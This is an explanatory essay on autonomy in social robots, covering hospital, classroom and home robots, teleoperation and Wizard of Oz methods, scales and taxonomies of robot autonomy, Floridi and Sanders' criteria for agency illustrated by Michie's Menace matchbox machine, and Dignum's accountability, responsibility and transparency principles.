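# Autonomy in social robots: interactivity, accountability, adaptability and human oversight

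## What is a social robot, and who controls it?

A social robot has a physical body and is designed to interact with people through speech, gesture or other social cues. The World Economic Forum, in *How can we design social robots in the most ethical and equitable way?*, contrasts social robots with the industrial robots that work out of sight on factory floors. In the textbook *Human–Robot Interaction*, Bartneck, Belpaeme and colleagues (2024) illustrate the distinction with a warehouse robot. A robot that picks up a box in an empty building has to deal only with physics. If it carries the box to a worker who has to fill it, it must also approach that person safely and in a way the person finds appropriate, following manners that people take for granted but designers have to build into robots.

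People judge what a robot can do by its body. They assume that a robot with eyes can see them and that one with a mouth can talk, which helps newcomers use the machine but frustrates them when it falls short. In their second edition, Bartneck and colleagues allow that any robot working alongside people is social in some sense. A narrower definition, covering robots made for conversation and company, is more useful for questions of control because these robots spend their day with patients, pupils and relatives who have no training in how they work.

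A social robot's autonomy is roughly how much it does without a person directing it while it runs. Researchers have proposed several scales for autonomy, and the robots now in use differ a good deal in how much they have.

### Three robots at work

Expper Technologies, a company in Glendale, California, makes a wheeled robot about four feet tall for hospitals and nursing homes. It has a cartoonlike face on a large screen, and the company programmed it to behave like a seven-year-old girl. Golden (2025) reports in *Hospitals are leaning on an AI-powered therapy robot* that 30 health care facilities in four US states have it. The robot plays patients their favourite songs, plays a simplified tic-tac-toe with children, and leads nursing-home residents through memory games and breathing exercises. Before one boy had an intravenous line put in, a hospital specialist showed him the equipment and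 the robot played a cartoon of itself having the same procedure. The robot can comfort and distract patients, but it cannot fetch things because it has no arms.

In Chicago, robots have taught fourth-graders social and emotional skills, such as managing feelings and responding to conflict. The University of Chicago's *To teach social-emotional skills, does a robot need to pretend to be human?* describes an experiment with 52 pupils in three groups. One group worked with robots that talked about invented emotions and experiences, another with robots that kept to facts and said they had no feelings or friends, and the third had only the regular lessons. Both robot groups gained more than the third, and pupils often used more of the lesson's vocabulary with the factual robots. The robots supplemented ordinary teaching, so some of the gain may have come from the extra individual attention. A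 2026 meta-analysis of 146 studies, summarised in the Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robot 'Sally' set for classroom trial before privacy concerns halt project*, found that social robots could improve learning, but only with a teacher present. Robots that replaced teachers could not cope with spontaneous behaviour or unforeseen events.

In the home example, Brian and Brenda Marquis of Durham, New Hampshire, live with a Stretch 4, a wheeled robot that some people have compared to a coat rack. Brian has dementia and a brain injury from a car crash. Brenda, who uses a motorised wheelchair, cares for him, and they could not find enough home help. According to ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), the robot rolls into the living room several times a day. It asks Brian whether he wants to exercise, tells him to answer yes or no, and plays a workout video on its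 screen if he agrees. It also prompts him to eat lunch, drink water and take his medication. Momotaz Begum, the computer scientist whose university laboratory is behind the project, said she wants to reduce the burden on caregivers, who do far more than keep someone company.

### The people around the robot

A robot rarely has just one person in control of it. The user is the person the robot serves or talks with. An operator directs some or all of its actions while it runs. An overseer watches it and can correct or stop it, without necessarily directing it. The developer designs and programs the robot, and the owner acquires it and decides where and for what purpose to use it. *Design for Values for Social Robot Architectures* (Dignum, Dignum and colleagues) adds manufacturers and policy-makers to the people whose choices influence a robot's decisions.

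One person may fill several of these roles. At the hospitals that use Expper's robot, staff tell it where to go, when to go and what to do there, so they are loosely its operators. They may also monitor it. In the Marquis home, Brian is clearly the user. Brenda is a user too, since the robot reduces her work, and she is the person best placed to notice if it does something wrong.

People in these roles also exert control at different times. During design, developers decide what the robot can sense and do, and which actions it may take without asking. If the robot learns, it is then trained through examples or trial and error, and the people who choose the examples influence its behaviour, often without ever meeting a user. At runtime, while the robot is operating, the user can talk to it, the operator can steer it and the overseer can step in, if the robot's makers gave them a way to do so.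 Finally, someone can review recordings or complaints and change the robot's program, its settings or the jobs it does.

Expper's robot is an example of review feeding back into design. When children asked for its favourite animal, its developers first had it answer "dog", then "cat". When they tried "chicken", the children burst out laughing, so the developers kept that answer. Karen Khachikyan, the company's chief executive, told Golden that users had designed the robot in this way. But the children could not change the answer on the spot; they influenced it only through the developers, who watched their reactions and made the change.

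Time limits what each person can do. A developer may have months to decide how the robot should respond to a refusal, while an operator has a second or two before the silence becomes awkward. A review can prevent the next mistake but comes too late for the person harmed by the last one. An organisation may therefore have a great deal of control over its robot through design documents and audits, but very little while the robot is talking to somebody.

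### Ways of sharing control at runtime

Teleoperation means that a person controls the robot from a distance, by driving it, choosing its gestures or supplying its words. It is more common in working products than their lifelike manner suggests. Golden reported in September 2025 that Expper's robot was about 30% autonomous, with remote operators controlling the rest while clinical staff watched. By August 2026, the company's co-founder, Davit Martirosyan, had told Wessling (2026), for *How Robin, the robotic companion, keeps patients calm during hospital visits*, that software could handle most situations and people helped with whatever fell outside its scope. These two accounts do not establish that the robot became more autonomous. The 30% figure has no stated unit, and it would differ depending on whether it measured time, sentences or movements. The later statement is a company's description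 of its own product.

A Wizard of Oz set-up is teleoperation that the user does not know about. A hidden person, the "wizard", controls a robot that appears to act by itself, like the man behind the curtain in the film. Researchers use the method to find out how people would respond to abilities that the robot does not yet have, or does not yet have in reliable form. Speech recognition was long the typical case, with a hidden person catching every word so that the conversation could flow. Bartneck and colleagues advise experimenters to constrain what the wizard may do, so that every participant meets the same robot, and to tell participants afterwards that they were deceived. Teleoperation and Wizard of Oz can look identical from the control room, because they differ in what the user believes. For example, whether a child in hospital is in a Wizard of Oz situation depends on what the child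 has been told about the operators.

Two arrangements lie between full remote control and leaving the robot alone. With a human in the loop, a person takes part in the robot's decisions, for instance by approving an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the robot acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. If the person isn't paying attention, a robot that needs approval waits, which causes a delay, whereas a robot that is only being watched carries on and can make a mistake that nobody stops.

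Dignum and colleagues use "human-in-the-loop" broadly, for arrangements ranging from the autopilot, where the system is in control and a person supervises, to what they call the guardian angel, where the system supervises the person. Much of what they include would count as "on the loop" in the narrower usage.

The same robot can also move between control arrangements within an hour. In a hospital corridor, an Expper employee monitors the robot remotely as it navigates, and the robot stops if it loses its connection entirely. Stopping is reasonable for a heavy, wheeled robot that nobody is monitoring, but it would be a poor choice for a robot that is due to remind somebody to take a tablet, since a missed reminder may also do harm.

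### Scripts, rules and learning

How much control anyone has over a robot also depends on how it produces its behaviour. A scripted robot follows a sequence its developers wrote in advance. It greets the user, asks a question, waits, and plays one of a few prepared responses. Its developers can read the script and know everything it will say, but the robot has no useful reply when the user says something they did not anticipate.

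A robot that follows fixed rules checks conditions and acts on them, rather than running through a single sequence. For example, it gives a reminder if it is eight o'clock and the pillbox is still closed, and it stops if a person stands in its way. The rules can combine in ways that surprise their author, and two of them may call for opposite actions at the same moment. Somebody has to decide which rule the robot should follow. Dignum and colleagues observe that this decision is often left to the programmer, who may simply list the robot's possible plans in order of priority in a file. They think this usually works well for a robot with one narrow task, but badly for a companion whose several tasks serve different ends.

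A robot that learns changes its behaviour as a result of data or experience. Its program can stay the same while the values stored alongside it change. For example, a simple robot could count how often its user accepts each song it offers and play the popular ones more. A neural network does something similar with a very large number of stored values, called weights, which together determine its output and which no one can read like a list of rules. Some robots learn only before delivery, while others keep learning in use. Gulf News' *Meet LOVOT* (2026) describes a Japanese companion robot whose responses change over time with its interactions, so that each robot develops what its creators call an individual personality.

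LOVOT adjusts its reactions to a person's facial expression and tone of voice, The Straits Times reported in *Robots to mingle with seniors at care centres in Singapore*. A fixed rule could produce these adjustments, so they do not show that the robot learns. It learns only if past encounters change how it responds to the same smile later. The Singapore care provider testing the robots does not intend them to replace its employees in supervision or decision-making.

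Some social robots generate their speech with a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous quantity of text to continue a passage piece by piece. The model lets a robot compose an answer to almost any remark. Nobody writes these answers beforehand or can list them all, so the person in charge can no longer find out what the robot will say by reading its program. Yet the model's weights usually stay fixed during a conversation, so the robot may say something new every day without having learned anything. Developers can also combine methods, using a language model for small talk, a script for the medicine reminder and a fixed rule to stop the wheels. The World Economic Forum reports that language models increasingly shape how social robots behave, and warns of the biases that come with them.

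### Robin, Abe and Bob

An example from Dignum and colleagues makes these distinctions easier to follow. They imagine a robot called Robin that supports an elderly man, Abe. (Expper's hospital robot, also called Robin, is unrelated.) Abe's son Bob is his main caregiver and is often around. Robin tells Abe when to take his medicine and can hand it to him. It also picks up fallen objects and can order food. Depending on the circumstances, it may ask permission first or go ahead without it.

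Abe is the user. Bob is the natural overseer, and he may also be the owner. The developers are far away and finished most of their work before Robin arrived. The scene has no remote operator, although a company that rented out such robots might well employ some.

The three usually get along, but a conflict arises when Abe wants a pizza and his care plan prescribes a diet. Abe is an adult in his own home, so what he eats is ordinarily his own business. The plan is meant to protect his health, and Bob may take it more seriously than his father does. Robin can place the order, decline it, try to talk Abe out of it or ask Bob, and each option favours one person's wishes over another's. Robin's choice will depend on how its designers ranked the values at stake.

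Abe is hungry now, and Bob may be at work with his phone switched off, so Robin can't always wait for Bob's answer. If Robin had to ask about everything, Abe's glasses would lie on the floor until the evening, his midday tablet would come late, and Bob would spend much of his time answering questions. But Bob would learn about the pizza, or about a wrong dose, only afterwards if Robin never asked. The problem is how Robin can act promptly by itself and still be under somebody's control.

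## How is a social robot's autonomy described and measured?

Researchers usually describe a robot's autonomy on a scale that runs from complete human control to none. In *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, Beer, Fisk and Rogers proposed a ten-point scale for service robots, which help people at home or at work. They define autonomy as the extent to which a robot can carry out its own operations without external control. They drew on automation research, which already had scales for dividing work between people and machines. They think designers should ask what a robot should do, and to what extent, rather than what it can do, because a robot that helps with a task may also make new demands on its user.

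### From remote control to running alone

A robot senses its surroundings, plans what to do and acts. Its place on the autonomy scale depends on how much of this work a person does. Robin, the imagined robot that looks after Abe, could give him his midday tablet with very different levels of autonomy.

At the bottom of the scale, a remote operator sees Abe through Robin's camera, decides that it is time for his tablet and steers the robot's arm. The operator does all the planning. Near the middle, Robin detects that the pillbox is still closed and messages Bob to propose giving his father the tablet. Bob agrees and Robin hands it over, so the robot senses and acts but shares the planning with Bob. At the top, Robin detects the closed pillbox, decides what to do and hands over the tablet without first asking Bob, who may not find out until that evening, if at all.

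Small steps near the middle of an autonomy scale can make a large difference to human control. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a systematic review, uses a ten-point scale from earlier automation research. At level 4, the robot proposes an action, and the person can accept it or choose another. At level 6, the robot gives the person a limited time to veto its decision, then goes ahead. Suppose Bob's phone is off. At level 4, Abe gets no tablet. At level 6, he gets it when the time runs out, even if the dose is wrong, because Bob couldn't veto it. The scale describes what an overseer is allowed to do, so the level stays the same even when he is unable to do it.

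### One robot, several levels

A single number also can't show how a robot's autonomy varies across the stages of a task. The agricultural review divides a task into acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision and carrying it out. A machine may be highly automated at one stage and hardly at all at another.

Some designers still use a few broad levels, which can be convenient for the person choosing between them. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* describes a kitchen robot that people control with their gaze and with EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. At the first level, the user steers the robot, selects objects and commands each action. At the second, the user picks a landmark and the robot drives there, but the user still selects objects and commands actions. At the third, the user conveys only an overall intention, such as wanting a particular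 drink, and the robot does the driving and handling. Someone who knew only the level numbers could not tell that the step from the first level to the second changes little except navigation, while the step to the third changes several functions at once.

One remedy is to describe autonomy function by function. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, a systematic review of robots that help people through social interaction, examines which sensing and acting abilities researchers automate and which they leave to people. For clinical robots, *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting four linked matters separately: what the robot can sense, plan or carry out; what its software can recommend or explain; how far the work can go on without continuous input; and who sets goals, approves risky actions, can override the system and remains accountable. A report of this kind on Expper's hospital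 robot would tell a hospital much more than the figure of 30% autonomy does, including whether the remote operators drive the robot, choose its words or do both.

It also matters whom the robot is autonomous from. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* describes an approach in which an agent that depends on another to complete a task is not autonomous from it for that task, but may be for other tasks. Robin might pick up Abe's glasses without help but need Bob's approval to order food. The same work distinguishes self-sufficiency, the ability to do a task without outside help, from self-directedness, the ability to choose one's own goals. A robot that gives out tablets perfectly for a year is self-sufficient at that task, even though a doctor and a programmer chose all its goals.

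### Contact and intervention

The usual scale of autonomy comes from machines that people wanted to run unattended. A more autonomous machine needed less attention, so it had less contact with people. Baraka, Alves-Oliveira and Ribeiro (2019), in *An extended framework for characterizing social robots*, point out that this makes it odd to speak of autonomy in a robot built for interaction. People expect a highly autonomous social robot to hold longer and more natural conversations, and the extra contact does not make it less autonomous.

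The interview study *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* distinguishes how often people interact with a robot from how intense the interaction is. More autonomy means less frequent contact. A worker must attend to a teleoperated robot throughout its task, but can give a delivery robot its orders and then leave it alone for a while. More intense contact, however, requires more autonomy, because a robot that talks and responds to emotional cues has to perceive and react to its social surroundings by itself.

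Baraka and colleagues define a social robot's autonomy as the extent to which it can do the tasks it was designed for, or sets itself, "without external intervention". They stress that they chose the word "intervention" rather than "interaction". If Abe and the robot Robin chat about football for an hour, this doesn't reduce Robin's autonomy, because chatting is one of its tasks. But if an operator types Robin's half of the conversation, Robin has very little autonomy, even though Abe may hear exactly the same words.

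The boundary is harder to draw when the user corrects the robot. If Abe says, "No, the other glasses," he is making ordinary conversation but also changing what Robin does next. Researchers who count every such remark as an intervention will rate a talkative, obliging robot as less autonomous than one that ignores its user, while those who count none will miss the times Abe has to correct the robot's mistakes. The definition does not settle which remarks to count, so researchers who report the number of interventions need to explain how they decided.

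Baraka and colleagues also want autonomy to cover learning as well as control, because many ways of teaching a robot involve people. In active learning, the robot asks a person about cases it is unsure of. In learning by demonstration, someone shows it what to do, and in other methods a person corrects it as it acts. A robot might therefore drive, speak and hand things over without an operator but still depend on someone to teach it each new task. A scale based only on control at the moment of action would not measure this dependence.

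They propose five dimensions for assessing a social robot:

- perceiving the people and things around it
- modelling them, for example by inferring what a person intends
- planning actions
- carrying out plans within physical and social constraints
- learning through interaction

The levels can differ completely between dimensions. In some semi-autonomous robots, for instance, people do all the perceiving.

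The same authors separate autonomy from intelligence. A traditional manufacturing machine may run entirely by itself with very little intelligence. For a given task, though, a robot's intelligence limits how autonomous it can be, and its designers choose how much autonomy to give it within that limit. For example, a company that could let Robin order Abe's food unsupervised may still decide to have it ask Bob.

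### What researchers mean by the word

In *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) examined how researchers use the term "autonomy". They searched two conferences and two journals in the field for work published up to July 2023 with a word beginning "auton" in its title, abstract or keywords. They excluded short formats such as extended abstracts and videos, which left 500 papers.

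Only 235 of these papers stated or implied a definition of robot autonomy, and 98 of those stated one outright. Another 238 used the word only as a label, as in "autonomous robot". In 16 papers, robot autonomy came up only in a summary of earlier work, and 11 were about human autonomy. Of the 235 papers with a definition, 178, or about three-quarters, used what Kim and colleagues call operational autonomy, meaning that the robot runs without a human operator. Kim and colleagues assumed that the word also had this meaning, if any, in the papers that used it only as a label.

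The counts involve some judgement. Four researchers annotated the first 40 papers together until they agreed on the categories. One researcher then classified each of the remaining 460, consulting others when the category was unclear. Implied definitions are easier to misread than stated ones, and 137 of the 235 definitions were implied. But a moderate number of errors would not change the main result, because the second most common meaning, shared autonomy, appeared in only 49 papers.

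### Six forms of autonomy

Kim and colleagues then sorted the meanings they found into six forms of autonomy, also drawing on philosophy and psychology. A paper or robot can involve more than one form.

Operational autonomy is the degree to which a robot works without a human operator at runtime. A robot vacuum that cleans a room by itself has a lot of it, while a robot in a Wizard of Oz experiment has almost none. Help counts as outside intervention even when the robot needs it, such as when a wheel breaks.

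Intentional autonomy is the degree to which the robot itself pursues a goal at runtime. The robot must represent the goal internally in some form, but it doesn't need to be self-aware. A game-playing robot that examines the board and chooses moves to improve its chance of winning has high intentional autonomy. A robot that wanders a building at random has none, even if no one is operating it.

Shared autonomy exists when an operator and a robot both act purposefully in a task. They may act at the same time, as when a robotic arm picks items off a shelf while a person sets its direction and speed. They may also take turns, as when someone carries a robot vacuum from room to room and it cleans each one alone. Kim and colleagues call shared autonomy high when the two are about equally involved, so a high rating does not indicate how much either one does.

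Non-deterministic autonomy is the degree to which people have not specified the robot's behaviour before runtime. A robot instructed to go "forward one metre, turn left, forward one metre" has little of it, and one given only a destination has more because it works out the route itself. Kim and colleagues say they do not know how to measure this form of autonomy. One could count the conditional statements in the program or the kinds of places where the robot can work, but the program would still determine what the robot did in a given situation.

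Cognitive autonomy is the degree to which a robot performs mental work such as reasoning, deciding and learning. It includes choosing an action on moral grounds and, in a few studies, disregarding a human command. Physical autonomy concerns bodily action. A robot that can roam has more of it than one confined to a pen, and a drone that recharges itself has more than one that needs a person to change its battery.

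In this scheme, full operational autonomy has a fairly clear meaning: operators are almost entirely uninvolved. Full cognitive or physical autonomy is harder to define. A manufacturer that advertises a "fully autonomous" companion robot may therefore mean only that no one is operating it, while a buyer imagines a robot that can make wise decisions.

Skillicorn, Billingsley and Williams (2018) offer a rival definition in *The Design Space of Social Robots*. They call a robot autonomous if it generates its own tasks in addition to those it is given, and ranks them all by importance. Looking after itself, for example by recharging, is probably not enough. Robin would qualify if it noticed Abe's glasses on the floor, gave itself the task of picking them up, and postponed that task because his tablet was due.

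This definition can rank systems in the opposite order from the usual scale. A robot vacuum that starts when its owner presses a button and cleans until it has finished has high operational autonomy, but Skillicorn and colleagues class the Roomba as a conventional system. Their examples of autonomous systems include an unmanned aircraft, even in piloted mode. They think very few systems meet their definition yet, and they warn that a robot that does can surprise the people around it. If Robin invents tasks, Bob, as overseer, can't check those tasks in advance, a problem that doesn't arise merely because a robot has no operator.

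### One scale or two

Kim and colleagues describe autonomy at runtime on two axes, one for the operator's involvement and one for the robot's goal-directed involvement, so either can rise without the other falling. The usual scale, which they reject for runtime, divides a fixed amount of control between the person and the robot, so if the person has 90%, the robot has 10%.

Describing a robot's autonomy takes two axes, one for how much the robot does for itself and one for how much an operator is involved. A single scale works for a teleoperated robot, which does little by itself and has a busy operator, and for a robot vacuum, which pursues its goal with no operator. It does not work for a swarm of drones, which do a lot for themselves while a person is also heavily involved in directing them, or for a robot that wanders with neither an operator nor a goal. A single scale would place the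 swarm near the teleoperated robot, because both have a busy operator, and the wandering robot beside the vacuum, because neither has one.

The two axes suggest that a robot can do much of the work while a person keeps a great deal of control. In Robin's medicine round, the robot's autonomy and the person's control are not shares of a fixed total. Suppose Robin finds Abe, recognises the right compartment of the pillbox, waits until he has finished his soup and holds out the tablet. Abe's son Bob has set the permitted doses, follows on his phone and can cancel the handover. If Bob had to decide when to offer the tablet, he would have more work and his father would be no safer. Removing the cancel button would reduce Bob's control without making Robin more capable.

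It better fits decisions that only one party can make. If Abe wants a pizza now, Robin either places the order on its own authority or waits for Bob. They can divide the work of choosing a restaurant and finding out the price, but one of them has to make the final decision. Involvement is also different from control. Bob might spend all afternoon answering Robin's messages and still be unable to stop the arm in time. Kim and colleagues' axes measure how much each party takes part, so anyone assessing Bob's control would also have to find out which actions he can change and how quickly.

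### Why studies of trust disagree

Loose definitions of autonomy become a practical problem when people use experiments to decide how a robot should behave. Kim and colleagues cite one study in which greater robot autonomy increased trust and another in which it reduced trust. They suggest that both results could be right, because the first study seems to have measured autonomy by how much people intervened and the second by the robot's cognitive abilities. People might trust a robot more if it needs less help, but less if it seems to think for itself.

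This explanation is plausible, but a literature review cannot confirm it because the studies it compares may also differ in their tasks, settings and participants. An experiment could test it directly by varying both forms of autonomy. Some participants would meet a robot with an operator and others would meet a robot without one. Within each group, the robot would use simple reasoning with some people and elaborate reasoning with the rest. If Kim and colleagues are right, removing the operator should raise trust and making the robot's reasoning more elaborate should lower it.

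Even "how much people intervene" can refer to either the user or an operator. The study that found greater trust compared exercise robots that personalised the sessions themselves with robots that users personalised. If Robin starts choosing Abe's exercises for him, Abe has less to do, but any operator working behind the scenes has as much to do as before. A finding about taking choices over from a user may not hold for a robot that has lost its operator, so citing it as a reason to leave Robin unsupervised would be risky.

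Kim and colleagues report research in which people judged a robot more autonomous and intelligent when it looked more human and was introduced with a story about it instead of a plain instruction manual. An experimenter who wants to change only the level of autonomy therefore has to keep the robot's appearance and introduction the same, and ask participants afterwards who they thought was in control.

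Beliefs about control can affect behaviour as well as opinions. In an experiment by Torre and colleagues (2021), which Kim and colleagues cite, people were less likely to swerve to avoid a collision with an autonomous robot than with a teleoperated one. They may have relied on the autonomous robot to get out of the way, or felt that a robot controlled by a person deserved more courtesy. The difference matters for safety because if people rely on the robot to give way, its designers must make sure that it does.

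Research on robots as a threat involves a more specific kind of autonomy. Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) claimed in their title that autonomous robots threaten human identity, uniqueness, safety and resources. According to Kim and colleagues, the autonomy in that work included the ability to disregard human commands. Only one of the 500 papers in Kim and colleagues' review used this ability, although several cited the 2017 work. The 2017 result is much more relevant to a Robin that refuses to order Abe's pizza than to one that works all day without an operator and does what Abe tells it.

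People may also feel that a robot's autonomy reduces their own, or they may find that its help lets them do more for themselves. Kim and colleagues give the example of people who hesitate to start an interaction with a robot. If autonomy means that the user has less control, they seem to be reacting to losing control. If it means a sophisticated mind, they may be reacting to an intelligence they find threatening. If Abe is worried about losing control, a reliable way of stopping Robin might reassure him. If he finds Robin's intelligence threatening, he might still be uneasy even with a stop button, and showing him how little Robin understands could help more.

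## Why do interactivity and adaptability belong to the account?

Robots that run without an operator would all get the same score on a scale of operator involvement, even if they differ in how they respond to people and whether they change with use. One in the entrance hall of a care home might announce lunch at noon, whether or not anyone is there. Another might answer residents' questions about the menu from a fixed list, so residents can affect what it says next. If it also counts which dishes people ask about and changes its suggestions to match, it may behave differently next month from how it did when the home tested it.

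Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, use interactivity, autonomy and adaptability as criteria for whether something counts as an agent, meaning a source of actions. They wanted a stricter test than whether something affects its surroundings, since an earthquake would pass that one. They also wanted a test that could include software, animals and companies without first settling whether these have minds or free will.

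### States and rules

Their account treats the thing under study as a system that moves between states. A state is the set of values of the system's properties at a given moment. Robin's state might include its room, its battery charge and whether it is holding a tablet. Transition rules determine which states can follow a given state, and they may allow more than one.

A system is interactive if it and its environment can act on each other, as when Abe speaks and Robin turns towards him, or Robin speaks and Abe looks up. It is autonomous if it can change state without directly responding to an interaction, as when Robin leaves for its charger although nobody has spoken to it or touched it. It is adaptive if its interactions can change its transition rules. Suppose Abe keeps refusing to exercise before breakfast, and Robin begins to suggest it in the afternoon instead. Abe's refusals have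 then changed Robin's rule for picking a time, as well as what it did on those mornings.

This kind of autonomy differs from operational autonomy. Floridi and Sanders describe a hospital thermostat that monitors the patients' condition as well as the room temperature and controls the heater. It could run for years without an operator, yet they count it only as interactive, because every change it makes is a response to a reading. To count as an agent, it would also have to change state by itself and regulate its own operating criteria.

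### What the observer can see

Whether a system meets the criteria depends on which of its features an observer takes into account. Floridi and Sanders call the chosen set of features a level of abstraction. Formally, it is a finite, non-empty set of observables, each of which is a variable with a declared type and a statement of what it represents.

They illustrate this with an overheard conversation. Anne says that "it" has an anti-theft device and has had a single owner. Ben says the engine is not the original one, and Carole says the spare parts are expensive. The three are probably discussing a car, and each has a different set of observables, roughly those of an owner, a mechanic and an insurer. A level with all of Anne's observables and some more is lower, or more concrete, than hers.

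Adding an observable can turn an apparently spontaneous change into a response. If someone can read a car's speed but cannot see the accelerator pedal, the car seems to reach 60 miles an hour by itself. Once they can see the pedal too, the car is responding to its driver. In a Wizard of Oz experiment, a child who sees only the robot sees nothing that prompts its sudden wave, so for the child the robot is autonomous by this criterion. For a researcher who can also see the wizard's keyboard, the robot is responding to a keystroke.

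The length of the observation also matters. Floridi and Sanders classify some everyday things by how they would appear through a video camera over about 30 seconds. In that time a rock does not interact with anything, but an observer who watched for long enough would see it erode.

### A machine made of matchboxes

Floridi and Sanders show how much adaptability depends on the observer by using a machine that Donald Michie built from matchboxes and coloured beads. Menace, short for Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, learns noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) by playing it. In *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, Michie (1963) gives a separate box to each of the 287 positions it can face as the opening player, treating rotations and reflections of the board as one position. Chalkdust's *Menace*, a magazine article about the machine, gives the number of boxes as 304,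 and Floridi and Sanders give it as about 300.

Each box contains beads whose colours stand for the possible moves. To find out the machine's move, a person takes the box for the current position, shakes it and tilts it forward. A V-shaped partition catches one bead, whose colour gives the move. The opponent replies, and the person goes to the box for the new position.

After the game, the person adjusts every box that the machine used. If the machine lost, the person removes the bead it played from each box. If it drew, they put the bead back with one more of the same colour, and if it won, with three more.

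A box holds two A beads, one B bead and one C bead, so the chance that the machine plays A is 1/2. It plays A and loses, so one A bead comes out and the chance of A falls to 1/3. In a later game the machine reaches the same position, plays B and wins. Three B beads go in, which makes six beads in the box and raises the chance of B from 1/3 to 2/3. The chance of C falls to 1/6, although the machine has never tried it. If the game with B had ended in a draw, only one B bead would have gone in, and the chance of B would have been 1/2.

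The reward multiplies only the bead that came out, not every bead of its colour, so a win with A from the original box would have left five A beads rather than eight.

Michie also made late moves change faster than early ones, because he thought the last choices before a defeat were more likely to have caused it. He put four beads of each colour in the opening box, three in the boxes for the machine's second move, two for its third and one for its fourth. The opening box has three possible moves and so starts with 12 beads, and a loss reduces the chance of the move played from 1/3 to 3/11. In a fourth-move box with one bead for each of three moves, a loss permanently removes the move played, because the machine can't play it again to regain the bead.

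Floridi and Sanders write that after enough games Menace can no longer make a losing move. But when Michie simulated the machine on a computer, with a somewhat different system of rewards, neither of two early runs against a random opponent produced infallible play. He thought the rewards and penalties were too strong, so the program reached conclusions too soon and never entirely got rid of them. He also found random opponents much harder to learn against than expert or predictable ones, since predictable play leads to fewer different positions. What the machine learns therefore depends partly on its opponents, and two machines with the same instructions can end up with different beads.

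### One game, many games and open boxes

Someone who watches a single game sees the opponent's crosses and the machine's noughts. Menace is interactive, because each side's moves change the board the other faces. Floridi and Sanders also count it as autonomous, since the position on the board does not fix the machine's reply. This stretches their definition a little, because after the opening Menace moves only when its opponent has moved. Menace also has very little operational autonomy, because a person has to shake every box. This observer has no reason to call it adaptive, because one game can't show whether earlier games affected its choices.

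Michie recorded the results of Menace's first tournament as a line of dots that drops one level for a defeat, rises one for a draw and rises three for a win. An observer who follows such a line over many games can tell that the machine is improving without knowing that it contains beads. Its way of choosing moves appears to change with experience, so at this level Menace is adaptive as well as interactive and autonomous, which makes it an agent.

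Floridi and Sanders conclude, however, that Menace is not adaptive, and therefore not an agent, at the level of an observer who has the written instructions and can look inside the boxes. The instructions are always to draw a bead from the right box, then add or remove beads according to the result. Only the contents of the boxes change, and those belong to the machine's state. The next move is still a matter of chance, but the observer can calculate the chance by counting beads.

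The machine learns in the same way whoever is watching. A person following the results sees a "rule" that includes the changing chances of each move, while a person looking into the open boxes sees the fixed procedure that produces those chances as the rule.

The robot that counts which songs its user accepts works in much the same way. A visitor who hears Robin play one song to Abe will notice nothing. Bob, who is there for weeks, may notice that Robin plays his father's favourites more often. A developer who can see the program and the stored counts will find a single instruction that doesn't change.

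Bob's view matters most for everyday supervision, because he can't assume that Robin will do next month what it did last month. If he tested it on the day it arrived, the test covered only the counts it had then. The people Robin meets also change what it does, whether or not they mean to. A grandchild who asks for the same song all weekend may affect what Abe hears after she has gone home. Interactivity and adaptability together let users alter a robot that no operator is controlling, which a measure of autonomy alone would miss.

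### Three characteristics and three demands

The computer scientist Virginia Dignum (2017) turns autonomy, interactivity and adaptability into demands on designers. In *Responsible Autonomy*, she proposes that AI systems should rest on accountability, responsibility and transparency (ART), which she presents as "extending and characterizing" the three characteristics. She does not match each demand to one characteristic. Accountability requires that people can derive a decision from the algorithms and data behind it, including the values and norms the system applied. Responsibility requires a clear chain from the decision to the user, owner, manufacturer, developer and anyone else who contributed to it. Transparency requires that people can inspect the algorithms and data and find out where the data came from.

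A year later, Dignum and colleagues applied the scheme to social robots. Citing Floridi and Sanders among others, they took autonomy, interactivity and adaptability as the main characteristics of such robots. They linked accountability to interactivity, responsibility to autonomy and transparency to adaptability.

The two lists are easy to mix up, and an error in their paper makes this more likely. Its abstract and introduction expand ART as "Autonomy, Responsibility and Transparency", but the section that explains the principles lists "Accountability" first. A reader who relied on the abstract would mistake autonomy, which is a property of the robot, for one of the safeguards and miss accountability, which lets people demand an explanation of decisions.

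"Accountable" and "responsible" also change meaning from one work to another. Floridi and Sanders call an artificial agent accountable if it is the source of a good or harmful action, but deny that it is morally responsible. Dignum wrote in 2017 that a learning algorithm could be responsible for a decision it caused but not accountable, because it could not answer for the decision. The disagreement is mostly about words, since both views allow that a machine can cause harm for which it cannot answer. In 2018, Dignum and colleagues reserved ethical and legal responsibility for people and their organisations.

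### How well the pairings hold

The link between autonomy and responsibility is the closest, because Dignum and colleagues build it into their definitions. They describe autonomy as a scale that covers the choice of actions, plans, goals and motives, and responsibility as the point on that scale where a person is in charge. If Robin chooses its route and when to offer a tablet, while Bob and the doctor decide what the tablets are for, people are in charge from the level of goals upwards. The robot must be able to recognise errors and unexpected results and pass the decision to its user, with enough information about why it can't continue. A teleoperated robot has much less need of this, since a person is already making the decisions. The scale does not identify which person is in charge. Dignum and colleagues also state, without deriving it, the moral premise that greater autonomy "must come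 with greater responsibility".

They give less support for tying accountability to interaction. They write that accountability is necessary for trusted interaction, and that a robot should explain and justify its decisions to its users and others it deals with. This is reasonable, since someone talking to a robot is in a good position to ask why it did something. But they offer no evidence that explanations make people trust robots, or that the trust would be deserved. Interaction is also not what gives someone a claim to an explanation. If Robin hands Abe the wrong dose while Bob is at work, Bob will still want to know why. He would want to know just as much if a silent pill dispenser had given the wrong dose.

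They write that transparency "is associated with" adaptability, which is barely an argument. The matchbox machine, Menace, provides a better one. From its results, an observer can tell that Menace has changed, but not why it now chooses a particular square more often. The instructions don't explain this either, because they are the same whether the machine has played a thousand games or none. The observer needs to see the beads to explain the choice, and needs a record of the games to explain the beads. A scripted robot has nothing like the beads, so learning adds to what people must be able to inspect.

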